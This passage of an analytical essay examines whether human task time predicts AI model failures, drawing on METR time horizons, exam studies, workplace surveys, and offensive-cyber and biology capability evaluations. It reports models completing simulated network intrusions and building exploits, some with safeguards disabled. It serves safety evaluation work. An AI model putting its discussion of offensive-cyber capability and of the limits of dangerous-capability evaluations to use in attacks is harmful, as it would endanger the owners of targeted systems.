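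With a correlation of 0.38, models can still differ considerably. METR's March 2026 note compares Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, on public tasks that the older model did not always pass. On four of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Both models failed every run of another task, apparently a search through local files. If that task takes people about as long as the 24-minute search described earlier, Opus 4.6 failed a task about 20 times shorter than the RE-Bench tasks it almost always passed.

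### People and models on the same test

In psychometrics, the standard way to find questions that suit one group better than another is to test for differential item functioning. A question shows it if people of equal ability from the two groups differ in their chance of answering correctly. Ability must be equal because a gap between the groups might otherwise only mean that one is better at the subject. For example, a wordy mathematics question may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

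In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this idea to six chatbots, which they believe no one had done before. The chatbots took a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 human results. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. For each question, the researchers used the score on all the other questions as a measure of ability, then checked whether chatbots and people of equal ability had different chances of answering correctly.

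The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions, four of which favoured the chatbots and six the students, and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. The method then flagged no entrance exam questions, but it repeatedly and wrongly flagged three poor-quality chemistry questions, one of which was among the original ten.

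In the published success rates on the chemistry test, 107 of the 221 pairs of questions without ties (48%) are reversed, which is about what chance would produce. The proportion is similar among pairs in which the students' success rates differ by at least 20 percentage points, where 55 of 109 are reversed. In one such pair, 78% of students and 37% of chatbot attempts got the first question right, compared with 43% of students and 92% of chatbot attempts for the second.

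Of these comparisons, this result fits the shared-order assumption worst, but it probably overstates the problem. The chatbot results come from repeated runs of only six models and pool old and new versions with very different abilities. Zeinfeld and colleagues also gave each chatbot the whole test as one file and asked for a list of final answers, which is weak elicitation, especially for questions that need multi-step calculations.

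In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, ranging from the small Llama 2 to GPT-5, more than 4,000 questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the American SAT. They used a Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for the AI models, and compared this with its difficulty for students in field tests.

| Test | Rank correlation between human and model difficulty | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models pass | Easiest third for people: share that most models fail |
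|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

All four correlations are positive but weak. The formula for reversed pairs converts them to shares of roughly 37% to 46%. These figures are rough because many questions were easy for nearly every model. More than 90% of the models passed three quarters of the medical questions, which leaves little difference in difficulty for any measure to predict.

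In these tests, questions that are easy for people but hard for most models are very rare, while questions that are hard for people but easy for nearly all models are common. This is a problem for inability arguments, because it means that a question's difficulty for people is a poor reason to expect a model to fail it. On the medical exam, the models passed on average at least 63% of the hardest third of questions. If a typical model from this group failed an easy medical question, an evaluator who inferred that it would also fail a given question from the hardest third would probably be wrong.

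*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which much of the human order of difficulty also held for models, though the degree of agreement varied widely between subjects and tests. It also cites a finding that smaller models sometimes match people better than larger ones do, so agreement need not become more reliable as models improve.

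Exam questions also cover a much narrower range of human times than METR's tasks, since most take a few minutes at most. As in the dispute over R², the narrower range makes the relation between human difficulty and model failure look weaker. The exam results are therefore compatible with a real trend over a wide range of human times. But they suggest that, for two exam questions, human difficulty predicts which one a model is more likely to fail little better than chance on some tests and only moderately better on others.

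## Does the relation hold outside software?

Apart from exam questions, most of the evidence so far comes from METR's task suite, which mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields. Many threat tasks involve other kinds of work, such as reading research, planning, or writing to people, so an evaluator who uses human difficulty to predict which tasks models will fail needs evidence about those too.

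The 2025 essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* disputes that time can serve as a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. This is a good objection to comparing tasks from different fields. Within one field, human time might still rank tasks roughly by difficulty, and researchers can check whether it does.

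### Nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks in fields that included science, mathematics, video and computer use. Where a benchmark had published results for single tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR could estimate each model's slope. A slope of 0.25 means that each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 1.28. If more than half of the models had a slope below that, METR considered the relation too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful. The slope averages about 0.6 on METR's own suite, where each doubling divides the odds by 1.8.

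The relation was strongest on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, with an implied slope of roughly 1.4. METR estimated that easy problems take people 8 minutes and hard ones 40, a fivefold difference. To produce the same slope as METR's suite, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones. The time estimates are one researcher's rule of thumb, but no plausible error in them would explain a difference that large. METR suspects that the hard problems are also harder for reasons unrelated to length. If so, human time predicts failure well here partly because it rises together with some other source of difficulty, and the two might not rise together in another field.

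On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the relation weakened as models improved. The time experts took seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's failures, but was only weakly related to those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answer keys could explain the change, because even a perfect model is marked wrong on those questions however long they take people, and they make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. High scores alone need not weaken the relation when it is measured in odds. METR lists wrong answer keys as a possible cause but had not tested this, and the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of times. Whatever the cause, a strong model's few remaining failures on a test like this are a poor basis for claims about harder tasks.

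Relative to task length, models were weakest at computer use. In March 2025 the best models' horizons on tasks that involve operating a desktop or website were 40 to 100 times shorter than their horizons in software and reasoning, partly because models often clicked in the wrong place. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind, so these figures are now out of date. METR had only overall scores for these benchmarks, so it assumed how steeply success falls as tasks get longer (a slope of 0.6). The comparison therefore shows that models were much worse at computer use than at software tasks of the same length, but it doesn't show that longer computer-use tasks were harder for them than shorter ones.

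In early 2025, models that struggled with a few minutes of clicking could complete an hour of programming, and self-improvement would depend far more on programming. This gap undermines the guess, which even *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls reasonable, that models which routinely fail because they cannot use a cursor also cannot yet improve themselves.

### Video length and price

For some of the weak results in its comparison, METR used a proxy for human time. On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, the proxy was the length of the video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. That is a slope of roughly 0.15, well below METR's cut-off. But a person can skip to the relevant part of a video, so answering a question about an hour-long video may take less than an hour.

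METR then tried a better stand-in for human time, the total length of the video segments needed to answer a question. It ran GPT-4o mini on the 3,000 questions of another video benchmark, CG-Bench. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. Measured human times might still have predicted the failures, but METR could not find any such measurements.

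Price, another stand-in for human time, did not predict success on SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs, even though METR thought they needed skills similar to those in its own suite. Neither result shows that human time is a bad predictor, because nobody timed people on the tasks. Both results matter to evaluators, who usually have no measured times for threat tasks and have to use a stand-in of their own.

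### Thousands of workplace tasks

The largest study outside software, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found a real but very shallow relation. It started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation.

1. GPT-4 screened 18,786 tasks and kept the 63% on which it estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time.
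2. GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed to do the task.
3. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, each wrote a response of up to 700 words.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long the task would take and rated each response from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written it. A 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the response without edits.

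The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Workers judged 60% of responses acceptable. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered the natural log-odds of success by 0.27, which is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from 60%. The fitted success rate falls from about 67% on 15-minute tasks to 53% on 40-hour tasks.

There are too many ratings for chance to plausibly explain the decline. The decline supports the weakest version of the shared-order assumption, that success falls on average as tasks get harder for people, but it gives almost no support to an inability argument. An evaluator who knew only the line would still think a model that had just failed a 15-minute task was more likely than not to pass a 40-hour one. The true chance is somewhat lower, because failing the first task suggests a weaker model.

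Averaging can make human time look like a better predictor than it is for individual ratings. When Mertens and colleagues grouped the tasks into ten bands by length, human time explained 91% of the variation between the bands' average success rates. For individual ratings, the pseudo-R², a comparable measure, was 0.005. Pseudo-R² tends to be low for yes-or-no outcomes, but 0.005 is low even for those.

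The slope was significantly negative in 11 of the 22 job families, ranging from −0.14 per tenfold increase (office support) to −0.39 (personal care). In the other 11, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. Several of those families had too few ratings for a precise estimate. Legal work, for example, had 600, and its confidence interval includes slopes steeper than the overall average. The result for healthcare practitioners is more informative because it is based on 5,235 ratings. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.08, so even the steepest slope in that interval is shallower than the average for the whole survey.

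### The two studies on one scale

Mertens and colleagues measure the slope per tenfold increase in human time, while METR measures it per doubling. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is about 0.08 per doubling. At that slope, a time horizon on these tasks would be meaningless by METR's rule.

Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the slope from METR's own data and got 1.08. If that too is per tenfold increase, it equals 0.33 per doubling, about half of METR's usual figure, possibly because METR fits each model separately, whereas a single curve through models of very different ability comes out shallower. With this estimate, the two studies' slopes differ about fourfold instead of sevenfold. The table shows the success rate each slope implies when a model that succeeds 60% of the time on one task attempts another that takes people 16 times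 as long.

| Slope | Fall in log-odds per doubling | Success on the longer task |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, average of separate models | 0.6 | 12% |
| METR's suite, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 29% |
| METR's cut-off for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 36% |
| Workplace tasks in the survey | 0.08 | 52% |

### Explaining the gap

The difference between the two studies' results is probably due more to how they chose, timed and graded their tasks than to the move away from software. In the survey's computer and mathematical occupations, the slope was −0.29 per tenfold increase, almost the same as in the survey as a whole.

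The range of task lengths and the pooling of AI models explain little of the difference between the two slopes. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. They also fitted a separate curve to each AI model in their own data, and with few exceptions these curves were no steeper than the combined one.

METR mostly timed people, while the survey asked workers for estimates. Random errors in the times would flatten the slope, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs. By METR's figures, its own researchers' estimates were typically off by a factor of about two. Survey workers may have made larger errors, though. A worker who read a 150-word example about preparing a budget may have reported how long budgets take at work, when the example itself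 would take only an hour. A 700-word answer is unlikely to contain 40 hours of work, so some of the long tasks were probably much shorter than reported.

Subjective grading also adds noise, though the effect is probably modest. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each grader independently reversed the right verdict at a constant rate, that level of agreement would shrink the fall in success by about a third. The slope was the same among workers who had passed every attention check, so careless rating does not explain it. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. METR's programs test whether code works, but a worker can only read a plan for a month-long project and judge whether it looks right. If flaws are harder to spot in answers to longer tasks, the ratings would overstate how well models do on them.

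The choice of tasks probably matters more. GPT-5 rejected any example that a language model could not complete in text from the information given. That would exclude long tasks that require opening files, waiting for results or negotiating with colleagues, and leave the long tasks that most resemble short ones. The models also wrote a single response of similar length whether the task took people 15 minutes or a week. Unlike on METR's suite, they did not have to take a long series of actions, any of which could go wrong.

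*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these explanations. Its 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The models won most often on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

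GDPval still shows the relation, even though, like the workplace survey, it relies mostly on work outside software, reported times and expert opinion. None of these is therefore enough to hide it. But GDPval's tasks come from real work, most include reference files, and models must produce documents, spreadsheets or slides, often using tools. The survey's flat slope is therefore more likely due to its task selection and its use of single short responses.

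The evidence from GDPval also has a weakness, because a model can lose to a professional and still produce usable work. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the comparisons that GPT-5 lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but worse than the professional's. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Win rates could therefore fall as tasks get longer simply because professionals do better work when they spend more time on it, even if the models' work remains usable.

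The slope for ordinary use of AI models falls between those in the two studies. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take humans longer. According to The Decoder, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks under one hour and 45% of tasks over five hours, in a sample of a million requests sent through Anthropic's developer interface in November 2025. If typical tasks in those groups take half an hour and eight hours, the slope is about 0.15 per doubling of human time. But Claude itself judged whether it had succeeded and how long a human would take, and people tend to give a model the long tasks they expect it to manage.

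These results suggest that how well human time predicts failure depends on what the model has to do in the threat task. If it has to carry out a long operation itself, METR's steeper slope is the better guide. If it only has to give a person a good written answer about a long project, the workplace survey is the better guide, and the project's length is little reason to expect the model to fail.

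### Success multiplied over steps

The usual explanation for why length matters is that longer tasks have more steps, and a model has to complete all of them. If the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, doubling their number squares the chance of completing the task. For example, a model with a 99% chance of completing each step has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps and a 13% chance of completing 200.

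Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that giving each model a half-life fits METR's original results about as well as METR's own curve. On this account, a model's success rate halves each time task length increases by a fixed amount, so a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. The account also predicts that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR had measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord warned that nobody knew whether the account would hold on other sets of tasks.

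Ord changed position in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allowed the failure rate to change during a task and found that it fell for every model. This makes a large difference to predicted success on tasks far beyond a model's horizon, which inability arguments are usually about. For a task ten times longer than the 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 0.1% chance of success. Hamilton's curve, with a parameter value typical of the models, gives about 6%, and METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 12%. Hamilton found that the last two curves fit the data almost equally well.

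The failure rate could also appear to fall only because the curve combines tasks with different failure rates. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half ten hours. After an hour, the model has failed nearly all of the first kind and hardly any of the second, so the combined curve drops quickly and then levels off, even though the failure rate within each task stays constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve like METR's cannot exclude this possibility, or even a failure rate that rises during each task.

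Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. Two passes are less likely than that if the rate falls during a task, and more likely if it rises. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the first data release, two passes were significantly more likely than a constant rate predicts. In the second release, the same was true of nine of the ten strongest models across all tasks, but of none when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with this data. If the pattern is real, either errors compound during a task, or difficulty increases faster with task length for models than for people. Testing the same task at several lengths could distinguish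 these explanations, but METR's suite has no such tasks.

The many-steps account also implies that human time should stop predicting failure in certain conditions:

- **More human time does not mean more steps for the model.** METR suggests this for video questions, which usually stay the same length however long the video is. It would also apply where people spend their time reading or calculating and the model does not need to.
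- **Mistakes are not fatal.** If a model can see that a step has failed and try again, extra steps cost it time but need not lower its chance of success much.
- **The steps do not depend on each other.** A report with one weak section out of ten may still be acceptable.

Mertens and colleagues explain differences in slope between job families with a model in which a response succeeds if the AI completes all the dependent steps before making a fatal mistake. The slope is steeper where longer tasks contain many more such steps, but it also depends on how unpredictable the AI's performance is. Because the survey did not count steps, a flat line could mean either that long tasks have few dependent steps or that success varies widely for other reasons.

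Even where the account holds, it supports the shared-order assumption only for tasks with similar failure rates per minute of human time. In early 2025, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use than in software, which under this account implies failure rates per minute 40 to 100 times higher. A ten-minute desktop task would then have been as hard for a model as 7 to 17 hours of programming.

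## Does human time predict which offensive cyber tasks models fail?

Among dangerous capabilities, offensive hacking has the most data on how long tasks take people. Security professionals have long trained and competed on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or computer to retrieve hidden text (the flag). Evaluators can give the same tasks to a model without harming anyone, and a program can check the answer. Three groups have fitted METR's curve of success against human time to such tasks. They mainly reported how fast time horizons are growing, but their data also bear on whether models fail the tasks that take people longest.

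### Three sets of human times

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) tested nine models on 552 tasks from five benchmarks, with human times from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software at the time. The curves relating success to human time fitted fairly well, with a McFadden pseudo-R² between 0.25 and 0.40. This statistic measures how much better the curve predicts passes and failures than the model's overall success rate does. The comparable figure in the survey of workplace tasks was 0.005.

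However, 362 of the 552 tasks require only writing a terminal command and take people at most four minutes, and Peters notes that all the long tasks came from security contests. The curve therefore mostly compares writing a command with breaking into a system. It could fit this well even if human time poorly predicted which of two contest tasks a model would fail.

Two parts of the design may also have exaggerated the relation. Peters stopped contest attempts after 15 or 25 tool calls, which restricts tasks with many steps more than short ones. Most of the human times are estimates that Peters, a software engineer, made with help from Claude 4 Opus. An AI model's estimate of how long people need may partly reflect which tasks are hard for models, which would make human time match model failure more closely than it should.

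Peters later helped form Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit that extended the work in 2026. Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* describes the new study as grounded in work with ten security practitioners. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours. Each attempt was limited to two million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write.

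Better models account for only part of the rise from six minutes to three hours. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months, and at that rate a six-minute horizon would have grown to about 20 minutes in the ten months between the two studies' best models. The remaining ninefold difference must come mainly from changes in the tasks, the human times and the limits on the models.

Task length and task type are still correlated in the Lyptus suite. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, lists seven benchmarks. Every terminal-command task takes people less than 19 minutes, and every task built on a real software flaw takes more than two hours. Only the contest tasks cover a wide range of times, from under five minutes to almost seven hours.

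The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more reliable human times. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses AISI's "narrow" suite, whose tasks are self-contained exercises that each test a single skill. Experts made timed attempts at over a third of these tasks and estimated the times for the rest. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors" because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. It does not name those tasks or give a slope or R².

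| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552 | 291 | 71 or 78, depending on the analysis |
| Source of human times | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | Study with ten professionals | Timings for over a third, expert estimates for the rest |
| Longest task | 25 hours | 6.8 hours | 12 hours |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on contest tasks | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
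| Horizon of the best models | 6 minutes (50% success) | About 3 hours (50% success) | About 2 hours (80% success) |

The UK AI Security Institute reports that models began completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and expert-level ones in 2025, so they reached these levels in order of human difficulty. This supports the claim that models succeed less often, on average, as tasks get harder for people, but there are too few levels to show much about whether the pattern holds for any two particular tasks.

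### Contest records as a measure of difficulty

For Cybench, one of the five benchmarks, Peters took human times from contest records instead of estimates. The human time for each task was the time until the first team submitted a correct answer. This reflects the fastest of many strong teams, not a typical expert, and Peters thinks this could explain much of the gap between the cyber and software horizons.

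Contest records can also rank tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. Teams may work on several tasks at once or take them one after another, so a fairly easy task that everyone left until late could have a long record. Luck and knowledge also affect the times. One task took the first team about seven and a half hours, and its solution used an already published result. A model that had memorised that result might find the task much easier than the record suggests. Peters is also nearly certain that many of the contest tasks were in the models' training data.

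Cybench tasks range from 2 minutes to 25 hours by contest records, so the longest takes 750 times as long as the shortest. In the Lyptus study they range from 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, a difference of about 10 times. Lyptus may have left out some of the tasks, which would explain part of the gap between the two ranges.

That matters when an evaluator wants a wide margin between a proxy and a threat task. Suppose human time predicts model difficulty as well here as it does on METR's tasks longer than a minute, where R² was 0.51. If two tasks were as far apart as the contest records suggest, the longer task would be easier for models about 1% of the time. If they were as far apart as Lyptus's times suggest, it would be easier 21% of the time.

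### How the token budget moves the result

Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the fewest tokens any model used to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2 with each doubling of human time, although AISI describes the variation around the trend as significant. This is good evidence that human time tracks how much work a model has to do, at least on tasks that some model has solved.

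It also means that a fixed budget cuts models off on the longest tasks first. Their failures then follow the human order partly because the evaluator stopped the run. Larger budgets lengthened the horizons several times over:

| Model | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, in the Lyptus study (50% success) | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |
| A recent frontier model, at AISI (80% success) | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
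| The frontier in AISI's 2026 analysis (80% success) | About 2 hours at 2.5 million | About 14 hours at 50 million |

The two longest horizons are extrapolations, since Lyptus had no task over 6.8 hours and AISI had none over 12. Lyptus also gave the larger budget only to tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If the model started those tasks from scratch, some of the gain could come from the second attempt.

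Token limits only partly explain why models fail longer tasks. The tokens a task needs grow no faster than its human time, so if token limits were the only cause, a budget 20 times larger should have lengthened AISI's horizons at least 20-fold. Because the horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, longer tasks must also be harder for models in ways that the extra tokens did not overcome.

Even so, a failure at 2.5 million tokens is weak evidence of inability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. A run at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60. A criminal group could easily pay that, so an inability argument based on a smaller budget depends on the attacker spending less.

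Fifty million tokens may not be enough to show what a model can do either. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks, and all ten were still improving at that limit. The models could submit repeatedly and were told whether each answer was correct. That advantage is fairly realistic in hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

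McFadyen and colleagues also ranked the tasks by how often models solved them, instead of by human time. Newer models gained most on the tasks that models had solved least often. This is partly because they had little room to improve on the easy tasks, but the hard tasks are also the ones an inability argument relies on. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so models do not form a perfect Guttman scale even when compared only with each other.

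### When models passed the longest tasks

AISI's narrow suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always completed five, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

AISI can still calculate a horizon for these models only because it limits them. Without the limit, they succeed so often that the curve never drops to 80% success. A horizon measured under the limit is useful for comparing models, but an evaluator cannot use it to claim that an unrestricted model cannot do a particular task.

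Mythos Preview also always passed the six tasks in the suite that take experts longest, so there are no failures among them to support an inability argument. It probably still failed some shorter tasks, since AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training) scored 73% on expert-level tasks. Each failed task would form an inversion with each of the six long ones. These failures would be evidence of specific weaknesses, but they wouldn't be a basis for predicting failure on a 20-hour task.

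Even after passing six tasks, Mythos Preview could still fail up to about 40% of eight- to twelve-hour tasks, at 95% confidence, if the six were a random sample of tasks that long. AISI adds that its tasks are too short to show how sharply success would fall on longer ones. The results therefore don't establish whether the model could carry out a longer attack.

Tasks can also stop being useful proxies even when people still find them hard. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes contest tasks that were very difficult for both novices and technically trained people, even when they had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. By June 2026, people with no security expertise could solve all of them with AI agents.

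### The gap in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of METR's two- to four-hour tasks but passed some that take people more than four hours. This looks like an exception to the pattern of models failing more often as human time increases. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* called the lack of successes between two and four hours the biggest eyesore in the data.

The band held only six tasks, so chance could explain why the model failed them all. With the model's horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 0.6, METR's curve gives it a 28% chance of passing a three-hour task. If the model either always passes or always fails a given task, it would fail all six about 14% of the time. At the model's 60% success rate on one- to two-hour tasks, it would fail all six only about 0.4% of the time, but that rate also comes from a handful of tasks.

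The critique suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking, but the evidence is circumstantial. Most of the tasks were security contests, and AI companies were treating hacking as a hazardous skill in early 2025. Testing this would require comparing the model's results on security tasks with its results on other tasks of the same length, and six tasks are too few for that.

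If the suspicion is right, the failures would be weak evidence for an inability argument, even though the tasks came from the threat domain itself. They would reflect a choice about training data, which the developer could reverse in the next model. Anyone able to train the model further could also fill the gap.

### Where models stopped in simulated networks

Real attacks require many skills in sequence, whereas most contest tasks test one skill at a time. To test whole operations, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with control of a small company's network. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range.

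The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later checkpoint completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three.

These success rates are lower than the range's length would predict. At 20 hours, the range is only 1.7 times as long as the longest task in AISI's narrow suite, which Mythos Preview always completed. With METR's typical slope, a model that passes 95% of 12-hour tasks should pass about 92% of 20-hour ones. Even the later checkpoint succeeded only 60% of the time, despite having 40 times as many tokens as in the narrow suite. Carrying out a connected series of steps seems to add difficulty beyond the extra time.

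The security company Irregular found the same weakness in earlier models. In its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model did well on separate tasks but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, and Irregular suggests that it could not reliably chain techniques together. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none of these scenarios and did worse when a task demanded prolonged coordination or time-sensitive decisions. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of three to ten hours in the Lyptus study, so an evaluator who relied on that horizon would have overestimated the model's performance on full operations.

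A count of completed steps does not show that the remaining steps are harder, because a model that gets stuck may never try them. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. People can also help a model past a step that stops it, so failing one step may not rule out an attack.

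Models soon got better at chaining steps. Both GPT Codex models had scored zero on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists scores from months later, with Mythos Preview at 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, at 36.7%.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and models pay no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not show that a model could attack a well-defended network. AISI then built harder ranges with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every attempt. An inability argument based on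 its failures would not have held for models released later the same year.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a weakness in a piece of software and then build an exploit, which uses the weakness to make the software misbehave. A contest task often involves both steps but has a single human time, so a failure does not show which step stopped the model. Models may not have improved equally at both.

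In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview also often built exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models could rarely do.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. No benchmark of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to distinguish between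 the leading models.

Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Because other tools had already searched the code, this result is not evidence that Mythos Preview is bad at finding flaws. The number of flaws a model finds also depends on how well funded the search is, so a large number from a well-funded search is not evidence that the model is much better than its predecessors. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

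## Does expert difficulty predict what models fail in biology?

Evaluators have at least an estimate of how many hours an expert needs for most cyber tasks, but biology benchmarks seldom come with times. Their designers usually report what share of experts answer correctly or how much training a task requires, and any times they give may be rough estimates. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a genomics benchmark whose designers estimated that each problem would take an expert 10 to 40 hours. In July 2025 METR listed ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, among the benchmarks that still needed human completion times before anyone could test whether time predicts failure. Nobody appears to have published that test since, so biology has no slope of failure against time to compare with those for software and hacking.

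Much of the work in biology is also physical. A model may answer every question about a laboratory procedure correctly and still not enable a novice to carry it out. Anyone making an inability argument therefore has to specify whether it concerns the model's answers or what a person can do with them.

### Experts and models on the same questions

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure practical troubleshooting of virology experiments. The leading model at the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialties, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI argues in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that the VCT is much better evidence about real risk than broad research questions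 or multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. This is partly because the VCT tests tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by working in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues compared experts with novices on the VCT and two similar tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues.

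| Test | Experts | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 28% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 41% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 25% |

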